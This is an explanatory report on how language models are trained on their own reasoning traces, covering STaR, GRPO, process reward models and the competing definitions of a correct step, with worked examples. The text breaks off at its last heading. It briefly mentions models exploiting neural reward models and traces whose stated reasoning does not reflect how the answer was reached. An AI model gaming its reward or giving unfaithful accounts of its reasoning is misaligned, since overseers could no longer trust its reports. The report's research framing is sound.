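# What counts as a correct step when models are trained on their own reasoning

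## What does it mean to train a model on its own reasoning traces?

Large language models tend to answer hard questions better when they write out their working first. Since about 2022, researchers have also used that working as training material. A model attempts many problems, some procedure selects or scores the attempts, and further training makes attempts like the favoured ones more likely. A person or a program therefore has to decide which working is good enough to learn from. Researchers have judged it by a human grader's opinion of each line, the chance that a line leads to the right answer, agreement with a known search algorithm, and acceptance by a formal proof checker. The best-known methods mostly check the final answer rather than the working.

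A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the question and everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Any reasoning written before the answer is therefore part of the model's input when it computes the answer, and can change the result. Because the draw is random, the same problem can also produce many different reasoning traces for a selection procedure to choose from.

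This working is usually called a reasoning trace, meaning the text between the problem and the final answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that the name invites readers to treat the text as showing how the model thinks, and they prefer "derivational trace". This report uses the common term without that implication. A step is one unit of a trace that a grader judges separately, and its boundaries are a matter of convention. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a step is a line, but elsewhere it may be a sentence, an equation or one move of a search.

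### Keeping the traces that end in the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out an early and simple version of the training loop. They began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a set of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples. Each round went as follows:

1. Put every question to the model, with the worked examples in front, and collect a trace and an answer.
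2. Throw away every trace whose answer is wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on the rest, that is, adjust its parameters so that those traces become more probable. Each round restarts from the original model, to avoid overfitting.
4. Use the new model to attempt the questions again, and repeat until the scores stop rising.

The loop produces no training data from problems the model never solves. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer as a hint and asked for a trace leading to it. They then stored the trace without the hint, as though the model had found the answer unaided. They called this step rationalization.

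On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning on bare answers. With the loop it scored 68.8%, and adding rationalization raised that to 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the loop's score was still low at 10.7%, but higher than the 5.8% from fine-tuning on bare answers.

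This procedure does not check individual steps. Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that traces leading to right answers are of better quality than traces that do not. How well this assumption holds depends on the task. In multi-digit addition, a mistake in the working almost always makes the sum wrong, so the filter removes the trace. On a five-way multiple-choice question, however, a guess is right a fifth of the time, whatever the working looks like. Their appendix includes traces with right answers and poor arguments. In one example, a squirrel is running home and the question is what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The trace includes the statement that squirrels are not small dogs and ends with the answer "tree". The statement is true but does not support the answer, and the filter would still keep the trace.

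They also found that the filter could fail badly. When they sampled more randomly to collect more right answers, more of those answers came with wrong reasoning, and models trained on them did worse. In the arithmetic task, the working eventually became meaningless.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

STaR trains a model only on traces that reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning gives the model's attempts numerical rewards and shifts probability towards the better-rewarded ones, so it can also make failed attempts less likely. The two methods are closely related because, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, discarding wrong-answer traces approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

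The version that matters most here is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that come from an automatic check. For each problem the model samples a group of *G* traces, and each trace *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. GRPO then computes an advantage for each trace, which measures how far it did better or worse than its group:

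$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the common case that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the problem is: a shop has 4 boxes of 6 eggs, and 5 eggs break; how many are left? The right answer is 19. An invented group of four traces might look like this:

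| Trace | Text | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 + 5 = 29. | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | 4 + 6 = 10. 10 − 5 = 5. | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 4 × 6 = 25. 25 − 5 = 19. | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are plus and minus 1. In the answer-only version of GRPO, every token gets the advantage of its whole trace. Trace D contains two false equations that happen to cancel, and training reinforces both as strongly as the sound working in A. Trace B opens with a correct multiplication, and its negative advantage pushes down the probability of that step along with the mistake after it. A and B share their first line, so their opposing pushes on it roughly cancel. Nothing opposes the push towards "4 × 6 = 25", so the model would learn the wrong product from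 this one group.

Over thousands of groups, this should mostly average out, because false products seldom lead to right answers and so are penalized on average. But this protection is only statistical, and it depends on wrong steps usually producing wrong answers, as STaR also assumed.

If all four traces are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated agent in which the step limit had to be tight, because with a generous limit every attempt would succeed and leave no signal. If just one trace in four is right, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to lopsided groups, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Some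 researchers omit the division, in which case the correct trace gets +0.75.

GRPO computes the ratio of each token's current probability under the model to its probability when the trace was sampled, then multiplies that ratio by the advantage to update the model. It clips the ratio to limit how far a single batch can move the model, and the standard form adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. PPO, an older method, needs a second network of comparable size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves much of that memory and computation.

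*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large-scale example of this kind of training. The company trained a large base model with GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems, sampling 16 traces per question. It rewarded traces for reaching a correct answer and for putting the working between the prescribed markers. During training, the accuracy of the model, called R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

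### Where a standard for steps can enter

Feedback that depends only on the final answer is outcome supervision. STaR and R1-Zero both use it. Process supervision gives feedback on individual steps, and usually relies on a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score each step of a trace. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on human labels saying whether the steps so far were correct. They also trained an outcome-supervised counterpart. It too outputs a score after every step, but its training labels say only whether the finished trace reached the right answer. A model that scores steps is therefore not necessarily one that learned from judgements of steps. (They also count fine-tuning on human-written solutions as process-based, a broader use of the term than the one here.)

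GRPO also has a version with process supervision. In *DeepSeekMath*, a PRM scores every step of every trace in the group, and the method normalizes those scores with the mean and standard deviation of the whole set. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end of the trace, so even under process supervision, a step's advantage can depend on the steps after it. For example, if a trace's three steps have normalized scores of +0.5, −1.2 and +0.3, tokens in the first step get an advantage of −0.4, tokens in the second −0.9, and tokens in the third +0.3. Training discourages the first step even though it scored well, because the scores of the later steps make its advantage negative.

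A developer who wants a standard for steps can apply it at several points. One is when filtering the training data. Kambhampati and colleagues describe pipelines that keep a trace only if human labellers accept every step, and others that use a trained grader instead of the labellers. The labels used to train that grader also set a standard, which carries over into every later use of the grader, along with any mistakes in the labels. In reinforcement learning, the developer can build the standard into the reward, as in the process version of GRPO. The developer can also apply it before selecting any traces, by having a program such as the search algorithm A\* write them.

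Training can also check only the final answer and not the steps. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that this offers "no guarantees of trace correctness". DeepSeek's developers chose this approach for R1-Zero, partly because they had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models.

A reward can also depend on a trace without depending on whether its logic is sound. R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, was trained with two such rewards. One was based on the proportion of words in the target language, which the developers added because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. It made the traces more readable but the model slightly worse at its tasks. The other, used for general requests, came from a safety model that evaluated the whole response, including the trace. Neither reward depended on whether each step followed from the one before.

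### Three separate questions about a trace

Answer correctness means that the final answer is right, whatever the trace contains. Trace validity means that every step passes a stated check against the problem and the earlier steps. Faithfulness means that the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give an example that separates the first two. They use computer-generated word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, there are 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), so the number of organs per manatee is 21 + 18. A trace could instead add the number of *manatees* to the number of ilea, which is also 21 + 18, and still reach the right final answer. The step is wrong because it counts manatees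 as organs, and it would give a wrong result if the number of manatees differed from the number of glands per manatee. Checking the final answer or the arithmetic would miss the error, but their program catches it by comparing the quantities a step uses with the ones it should use.

That program also misses some errors because it ignores which operation combines two quantities. A trace can pass every check and still end in a wrong answer, so whether a trace counts as valid depends on the check used.

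Uesato and colleagues counted errors in traces only when the final answer was right. They reasoned that a wrong answer is easy to detect and discard, while a bad trace behind a right answer is likely to go unnoticed.

Faithfulness is harder to check because it depends on what happened inside the model, and a check of the text can't observe that. STaR's rationalization, which gives the model the correct answer as a hint, shows how a trace can differ from the computation behind it. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, a man is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the question asks where he might be. The trace argues that people wait for flights at airports, then gives the hinted answer, "train station". The model evidently took that answer from the hint. Even if the trace had argued soundly for the train station and passed every check of its steps, the answer could still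 have come from the hint. A trace that contains a mistake may also be faithful, if the model's computation contained the same mistake.

### What published recipes reward

Puduppully and colleagues describe the reward in prominent published recipes from 2025 as primarily outcome based. Besides R1-Zero, they cite Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose traces were rewarded during training largely for leading to a correct answer.

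The evidence from 2026 is thinner and more mixed. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes an agent for long research tasks, trained using GRPO with an outcome-based reward. A fast judge model scores every sample, and uncertain cases go to a second judge. *EG-GRPO* (2026) trains search agents with an outcome reward plus credit for individual steps that is based on evidence relevant to the task. Across five search benchmarks, this beat plain GRPO by an average of 4.96 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.64 points with a 30-billion-parameter one. Outcome rewards therefore remained in use in 2026, sometimes combined with step-level credit. But both papers cover specialised search systems, so they are weak evidence of how developers train the largest general-purpose models.

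## What can "correct" mean for a single step?

Published work uses at least five definitions of a correct step, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean:

- The step follows from the problem and the steps before it.
- The step is true.
- The step is relevant, or makes progress towards the answer.
- The trace contains no error up to and including this step.
- The trace can still reach the right answer after this step.

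On a short trace with no mistakes, all five usually agree. An invented example is enough to separate them. Ana has three boxes of four pens and gives two pens away. How many does she have left? A model writes:

1. 3 × 4 = 12.
2. 12 + 2 = 14.
3. Giving away means subtracting, so 12 − 2 = 10.

It answers 10, which is right. The multiplication step is correct under every definition. The addition step and, less obviously, the subtraction step are correct under some definitions but not others.

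### Following, being true and making progress

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria in the literature into four groups: validity, groundedness, coherence and utility.

Validity concerns inference. In factual and commonsense tasks, a step usually counts as valid if the previous steps directly entail it, though some researchers only require that it not contradict them. In mathematics, validity usually means an accurate calculation or a correct logical conclusion. The arithmetic in 12 + 2 = 14 is correct, but the trace uses 14 as the number of pens left, which does not follow from a problem in which Ana gives pens away. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends explicit, mechanical checks of validity over judgements of plausibility where possible. A mechanical check that covers only the arithmetic would pass the pen step, as it would the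 manatee error described earlier.

The subtraction step is valid by entailment because it follows from the problem and the 12 pens in the multiplication step. It fails under the looser rule, even though it repairs the trace, because it contradicts the 14 just before it.

A step is grounded if it is true according to the problem and any documents supplied with it. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate how this differs from validity with the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. The step is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, which implies 1955. The addition step is both ungrounded and invalid. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) includes a rubric with a similar standard, called factuality, which gives a trace the top mark of 5 only if all its statements are accurate and grounded in the problem. The rubric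 scores coherence and utility separately, which is sensible because a true statement may do nothing for the argument, like the remark in the STaR example that squirrels are not small dogs.

A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains the 42. The addition step is coherent because it is clear where both of its numbers come from.

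Utility is whether a step helps reach the right answer, and it has two versions. One is progress along a known solution. In the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four given numbers, a grader can check whether "5 + 7 = 12" belongs to a solution such as 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. By this test, the addition step in the problem about Ana's pens makes no progress. The test is weak when the grader has only one solution to compare with. Ana's pens could also be counted box by box, as 4 − 2 = 2 and then 2 + 4 + 4 = 10, but a grader with only the multiplication solution would mark down every line. The other version is the value function, which is the expected reward from this point on. Here, that is the probability of reaching the right answer.

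Inconsistent terminology makes this harder to follow. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note that some researchers use "process reward model" for a model that judges whether a step is correct, while others use it for one that estimates the chance of eventual success. "Faithfulness" also has more than one meaning. Lee and Hockenmaier find that it most often means logical consistency with the question and earlier steps, rather than agreement with the model's internal computation.

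Lee and Hockenmaier also compared published results to see whether evaluators that are good at judging one criterion are good at judging others. Performance on validity was closely linked to performance on coherence, but less closely to performance on utility. On a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, it was not closely linked to performance on groundedness. PRMs trained on utility labels were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than PRMs trained from the same base model on validity labels. Researchers still commonly train on one kind of label and test on the other, so a low score may partly reflect the different definition of a correct step.

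*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes a PRM that first estimates whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency with the problem or earlier steps. It then uses those estimates to score how well the step advances the solution.

### No error so far

A grader can also judge the trace up to a given point instead of the step by itself. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. They consider the correctness of anything after an error "ill-defined", because later steps inherit the error. They therefore label prefixes, where a prefix is the problem plus the first *t* steps. The label *y<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 otherwise, so it can never go back down:

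$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t$$

The three prefixes of the pen trace get the labels 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is good and 1 is bad. The subtraction step is labelled bad although nothing is wrong with it. A trace that stopped after the addition step and answered 14 would also have a good label followed by bad ones, so these labels don't reward a model for noticing its mistake.

Labelling prefixes as valid or invalid amounts to finding the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts a prefix as valid if its score is at least 0.5 and predicts that the error is at the first step to fall below 0.5. It tests this on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the earliest wrong step or conclude that the solution has none.

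First-error labels leave open what to do with the remaining steps. Gadetsky and colleagues give the usual training objective for a PRM that assigns each step a probability *r* of being right or wrong. If the first error is at step *j*, training maximizes

$$\log p(j) = \log r(\text{step } j \text{ wrong}) + \sum_{t<j} \log r(\text{step } t \text{ right})$$

For the pen trace, *j* is 2. The objective has one term for the multiplication step and one for the addition step, but none for the subtraction step, so the PRM doesn't learn whether the subtraction step is correct. Jia and colleagues used a harsher convention for one comparison model, training it on labels that marked the first error and every step after it as incorrect. That model would learn that the subtraction step is wrong. Both conventions can start from the same human annotations, so knowing that a data set marks first errors is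 not enough to tell what a PRM learned from it.

### Two axioms, and what follows from them

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, observed that earlier work on step labels had relied on an informal idea of correctness and lacked a formal definition. (Their method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, repeatedly discards unpromising partial solutions and copies promising ones.) They proposed that every step, given the steps before it, is either correct or incorrect, and that two axioms hold for any solution:

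1. If every step is correct, the final answer is right.
2. If any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong.

Take a solution with the right answer. By the second axiom it cannot contain an incorrect step, so all its steps are correct. Hence a step is correct if at least one solution with the right answer contains it, following the same earlier steps. Feng and colleagues write this condition as

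$$\sigma(x_{1:t}) > 0$$

Here *x*<sub>1:*t*</sub> stands for the first *t* steps, and *σ* is the probability of starting with those steps among the model's right-answer solutions.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that a step contained in no correct solution is incorrect. The axioms alone do not quite establish this. If every continuation of some prefix fails, the first axiom implies that each failed solution contains an incorrect step, but that step could come before or after the one in question. Identifying the incorrect step requires a further convention. They treat every step after an incorrect one as incorrect, but acknowledge that other labelling schemes can mark such a step correct and describe the choice as "up to inductive bias". The choice does not affect their ideal score for a whole solution, because one incorrect step is enough to make that score zero.

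The pen trace ends in the right answer, so the addition step is correct under the axioms. The step is also correct in a different trace that stops there and answers 14, because the prefix "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 2 = 14" still has a successful continuation. The incorrect step in that trace is giving 14 as the answer. In the egg problem from the previous section, "4 × 6 = 25" also counts as correct under the axioms, because a second false equation cancelled the error.

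These results are strange if "correct" has its everyday meaning. The second axiom turns STaR's assumption that right answers indicate better traces into a strict rule, which describes harder problems poorly. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench's finding that invalid traces with right answers are common on harder problems, reaching 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Feng and colleagues meant their definition to capture what human graders label, but a human grader who understood the pen problem would surely reject the addition step.

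The condition also becomes very weak for a model that can correct itself. A language model gives some probability to almost any continuation, including one that begins "wait, that is wrong". Nearly every unfinished prefix therefore has some successful continuation, however unlikely, and would count as correct.

The value function replaces this yes-or-no condition with a probability. Under the axioms, a prefix is equally correct whether the model succeeds from it nine times in ten or once in ten thousand, but its value is 0.9 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. Researchers estimate the value from rollouts, which are continuations sampled from the prefix. A common rule is that a step is correct if at least one rollout succeeds. The addition step would probably pass under this rule. If the model has a 30% chance of correcting the mistake in each rollout, at least one of eight rollouts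 will reach 10 about 94% of the time.

When a step is labelled using a model's continuations (rollouts), the label depends on which model writes them, although whether the step follows from its premises should not. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions using rollouts from two different models, and the two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of steps.

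The choice of definition also affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole trace. Multiplying yes-or-no correctness labels works because the product is zero if any step is wrong. Multiplying values unfairly penalizes long solutions: five steps with a value of 0.9 each give 0.59, and ten give 0.35. Feng and colleagues found that taking the product consistently worked badly for scores that estimated value, but was competitive for a PRM trained on human judgements of steps.

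For the pen trace, the verdicts are as follows:

| Definition | 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the problem and the steps it uses | yes | no | yes |
| True of Ana's pens | yes | no | yes |
| Belongs to the reference solution | yes | no | yes |
| No error so far | yes | no | no |
| Some solution with the right answer contains it (axioms) | yes | yes | yes |
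| A rollout from it reaches the right answer | almost certainly | probably | almost certainly |

### Judging steps after an error

The subtraction step is an easy case because it does not use the mistaken 14. Suppose the trace had instead continued "14 pens shared between two friends is 7 each". The division is right, but the 14 is wrong. Calling this step correct ignores its false conclusion, while calling it incorrect treats it the same as a step that introduces a new mistake.

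In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) identify each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. They call a miscalculation or logical inconsistency within a step a native error. If a step is valid in itself but has an incorrect premise, they call it an accumulation error. A step is correct only if it is valid and all its premises are correct.

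To apply this, they ask a language model to list the premises of each step, then to check the step's arithmetic by itself and its logic against those premises only. They then trace the links between steps to find steps that rest on an error. The division by two would be an accumulation error, since its premise is the addition step. The subtraction step is correct, since its only premise is the multiplication step. Checking steps against their premises, rather than against everything written so far, improved the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. The method depends on finding the right premises, since a missed one can make a sound step impossible to verify, but even open models found about 90% of the premises.

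The same problem arises outside mathematics. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) classifies premises and conclusions separately, with different categories for correct and wrong conclusions drawn from false premises. In law, a false premise can easily lead to a conclusion that happens to be right, and a single label for the step would hide either the false premise or the right conclusion.

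### Self-correction and abandoned attempts

Models trained to produce long traces often go back on what they have written, which is where first-error labels are least suitable. Yang and colleagues tested three openly available PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. In one set every step was correct. In the other, the solutions contained mistakes that the model later corrected. The PRMs had to judge whether each solution was correct:

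| PRM | Accuracy, no wrong steps | Accuracy, corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness of PRMs on traces with self-correction. That is right if the goal is to recognize solutions that end well. But the test counts a solution as correct despite its wrong steps, so a PRM that applied the first-error rule perfectly would reject the pen trace because of the addition step and be marked wrong. The results therefore show that the first-error rule is a bad fit for such traces more than they show that the PRMs cannot spot errors.

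Yang and colleagues replaced it with two rules for steps that come after an error. Under error propagation, a step that builds on the mistake without correcting it or trying something new is also incorrect. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct. With these rules, the steps in the pen trace are labeled correct, incorrect, correct.

A labeller can also treat a later correction as evidence against an earlier step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a model judge that sees the step and the text that follows it. The judge is instructed to mark the step incorrect if the later text corrects a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. The subtraction step is then the reason to reject the addition step, whereas under the axioms it is the reason to accept it.

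Abandoned attempts are harder to judge, because they may contain no mistake. A model might write six valid lines trying to factor an expression, get nowhere, and switch to another method. Those lines make no direct progress toward the final solution, though they may have ruled something out. The noise-aware instructions count a "misleading direction" as a flaw, which could make the beginning of such an attempt incorrect. That seems too harsh if the aim is to train models that explore, since there was no way to tell in advance that the method would fail.

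Truth is also an awkward standard for text that the writer does not assert. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational may begin by supposing that it is a fraction, which is a legitimate step even though the supposition is false. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics do not accommodate the hesitation, backtracking and forward-looking assumptions in long traces. For example, "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" can score badly on validity and utility because it contradicts what came before and has little to do with the answer.

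### Skipped steps and step boundaries

If the pen trace were only "12 − 2 = 10", the step would still be valid, because the 12 follows from the problem, but it would be incoherent, because nothing in the trace explains the 12. Most readers would accept this omission but not the omission of half a page of algebra, and researchers have no agreed rule for how much a trace can leave out. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the statement "A part of something is present in that something", from a collection of science explanations. One group of annotators marked it as a necessary step and another as unnecessary.

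How the text is divided into steps can also change the labels, even if the reasoning stays the same. Suppose a grader treats the addition and subtraction lines as a single step: "12 + 2 = 14. Giving away means subtracting, so 12 − 2 = 10." The step now contains both a mistake and its correction. A grader who judges the step by its conclusion would accept it, and the trace would have no first error, but a grader who requires every statement in the step to be correct would reject it.

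Many researchers split a trace at sentences or blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier note that the layout of a trace depends heavily on the examples used to train the model, so steps from different models may vary in size. Yang and colleagues found that splitting long traces at blank lines broke up connected thoughts and produced too many pieces to label. They removed the line breaks from about 2,000 long traces, had language models divide the text again by meaning, and trained a model on the result so that it would write in units of this kind.

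### A definition for traces that backtrack

First-error labels remain a reasonable choice for short solutions that don't backtrack, and for finding where a solution first went wrong. For long traces that backtrack, a step is best defined as correct if it follows from the problem and any correct earlier steps that the trace still relies on. This definition rejects the addition step and anything that builds on it, and accepts the subtraction step.

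The propagation and cessation rules are a practical approximation of this definition. Yang and colleagues used them to train a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million labelled samples. Its F1 score on individual steps was 0.828, against 0.768 for the best of the other PRMs. F1 balances wrongly accepting steps against wrongly rejecting them. When each PRM picked the best of 64 solutions to problems from the MATH500 benchmark, theirs picked a right answer 81.6% of the time, against 77.8% for the runner-up. On the 2024 AIME problems it only tied for first place, at 26.7%. These results are encouraging but limited evidence, because they come from one generating model and rely on a model judge's labels.

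Jia and colleagues sketch a version closer to the full definition. They represent the reasoning as a graph that links premises to the conclusions they support. When the model withdraws a conclusion, the grader deletes it from the graph and judges only what remains. The pen trace would contain an error after the addition step and none after the subtraction step, so the label could improve as well as get worse. Jia and colleagues present this as a conceptual extension and report no experiment on it. The grader would need a reliable way to tell when a model has withdrawn a conclusion, and in the pen trace the model never writes that 14 was wrong.

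This definition does not measure usefulness. Every step of a long, pointless detour would count as correct if it were valid. To discourage detours, a developer needs a separate score for progress or the chance of success. Lee and Hockenmaier's comparison gives some support for using validity and usefulness together. Among the PRMs from the same base model, the strongest was trained only on examples whose validity and utility labels agreed.

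## How do people and model judges grade steps?

The most direct way to check whether a step is correct is to have someone who knows the subject read it. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI collected such judgements in 2022 and 2023 and trained models to imitate them. Because human labels are expensive, many developers now have a language model grade the steps instead. Automatic labels can be noisy, as *FreePRM* (2025) notes, so it matters how closely model judges agree with people and how closely people agree with each other.

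### Answers and steps on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K word problems. They measured final-answer error (the share of problems with a wrong answer) and trace error (the share of solutions with correct answers in which human raters found an incorrect step).

One model was trained with a version of STaR on its own reasoning traces that reached the right answer, and another was trained on human-written solutions. For each test problem, 96 solutions were sampled, and the final answer was either the most common one or one chosen by a reward model.

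| Training data | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer traces | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer traces | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

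With the same selection method, the two kinds of training data gave similar answer accuracy but quite different trace error. In one bad trace, the model multiplied 6 face masks a day by 2 days and got the right total, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". The best model overall, trained further on solutions chosen by an outcome-supervised reward model, had a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4%, compared with previous bests of 16.8% and 14.0%.

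The trace error rates are rough estimates, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw one, and 31.7% if one rater were enough. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to be meaningful.

Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised reward model did almost as well as the PRM. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other domains, because bad steps rarely lead to right answers in grade-school mathematics.

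The raters saw a reference solution and marked the first "major mistake" in the model's solution. A major mistake was a step that gave incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution, so even a true statement could count as one.

### The labels in PRM800K

At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the competition mathematics in the MATH data set) and far more labels. The labellers gave each step one of three labels:

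- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it is easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets the conditions for neutral and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** anything else.

These instructions combine several of the definitions in the previous section. They also require that a reader can easily check the step, so a correct result that skips half a page of algebra could get a negative label. Labellers could use the neutral label for ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid.

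The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. This keeps a grader from marking down a way of counting Ana's pens just because it differs from the reference.

In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several alternatives for each next step, and the solution continued from an acceptable one. This often led to long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. In the main phase, labellers worked through complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. On the pen trace, they would mark the multiplication step positive and the addition step negative, and leave the subtraction step unlabelled.

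Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to simplify the comparison with outcome supervision. Both kinds of supervision give the same information about a solution that is correct throughout. If a solution is wrong, both show that there is a mistake, and step labels also show where it is. Labeling the steps after the mistake would have given process supervision a further advantage.

They also chose to label "convincing" wrong solutions, which their current best PRM scored highly but which ended in the wrong answer, because a PRM learns little from obvious mistakes. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. They collected the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. Only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase were correct, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were. The data set therefore provides relatively little evidence about bad steps in solutions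 that reach the right answer, which were Uesato and colleagues' main concern.

Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions before they could start. After filtering, the training set, PRM800K, had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

### From step labels to a score for a solution

Lightman and colleagues trained the PRM by fine-tuning a language model with ordinary next-token prediction, where the token to predict after each step is the human label. The trained PRM can give a probability for each label after every step in a single pass over the solution.

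Using the PRM to choose between solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the individual steps were correct:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r(\text{step } t \text{ right})$$

An alternative to multiplying the step scores is to take the lowest one. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.97, and another has three steps that score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.99. The products are 0.74 and 0.88, which favour the short solution. The minimums are 0.97 and 0.90, which favour the long one. Taking the minimum avoids the length penalty described earlier, but it ignores every step except the weakest.

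In their experiments the choice hardly mattered. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems and counted how often the top-scoring solution had the right answer:

| Treatment of neutral steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counted as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The adopted rule counts neutral steps as positive, so a step does not have to make progress to be graded positive. A valid but useless step is penalized only slightly, for the length it adds.

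The outcome-supervised reward model did only slightly better than majority voting on this test, and the PRM did much better than both. Lightman and colleagues also tested the methods on 234 recent questions from American examinations in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions to each. The PRM chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for majority voting.

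These comparisons favour step labels, but the two reward models were trained on different solutions. To separate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than answer labels at every data size. The researchers also tried labelling a solution as correct only if the large PRM accepted all its steps. This worked noticeably better than checking the final answer, probably because it excluded many solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

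Lightman and colleagues think the amount of supervision explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in answer accuracy. In the small-scale experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and its advantage appeared with more data. Lightman and colleagues scored each chosen solution by its final answer alone, so the 78.2% does not measure how many were valid throughout.

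### How often people agree

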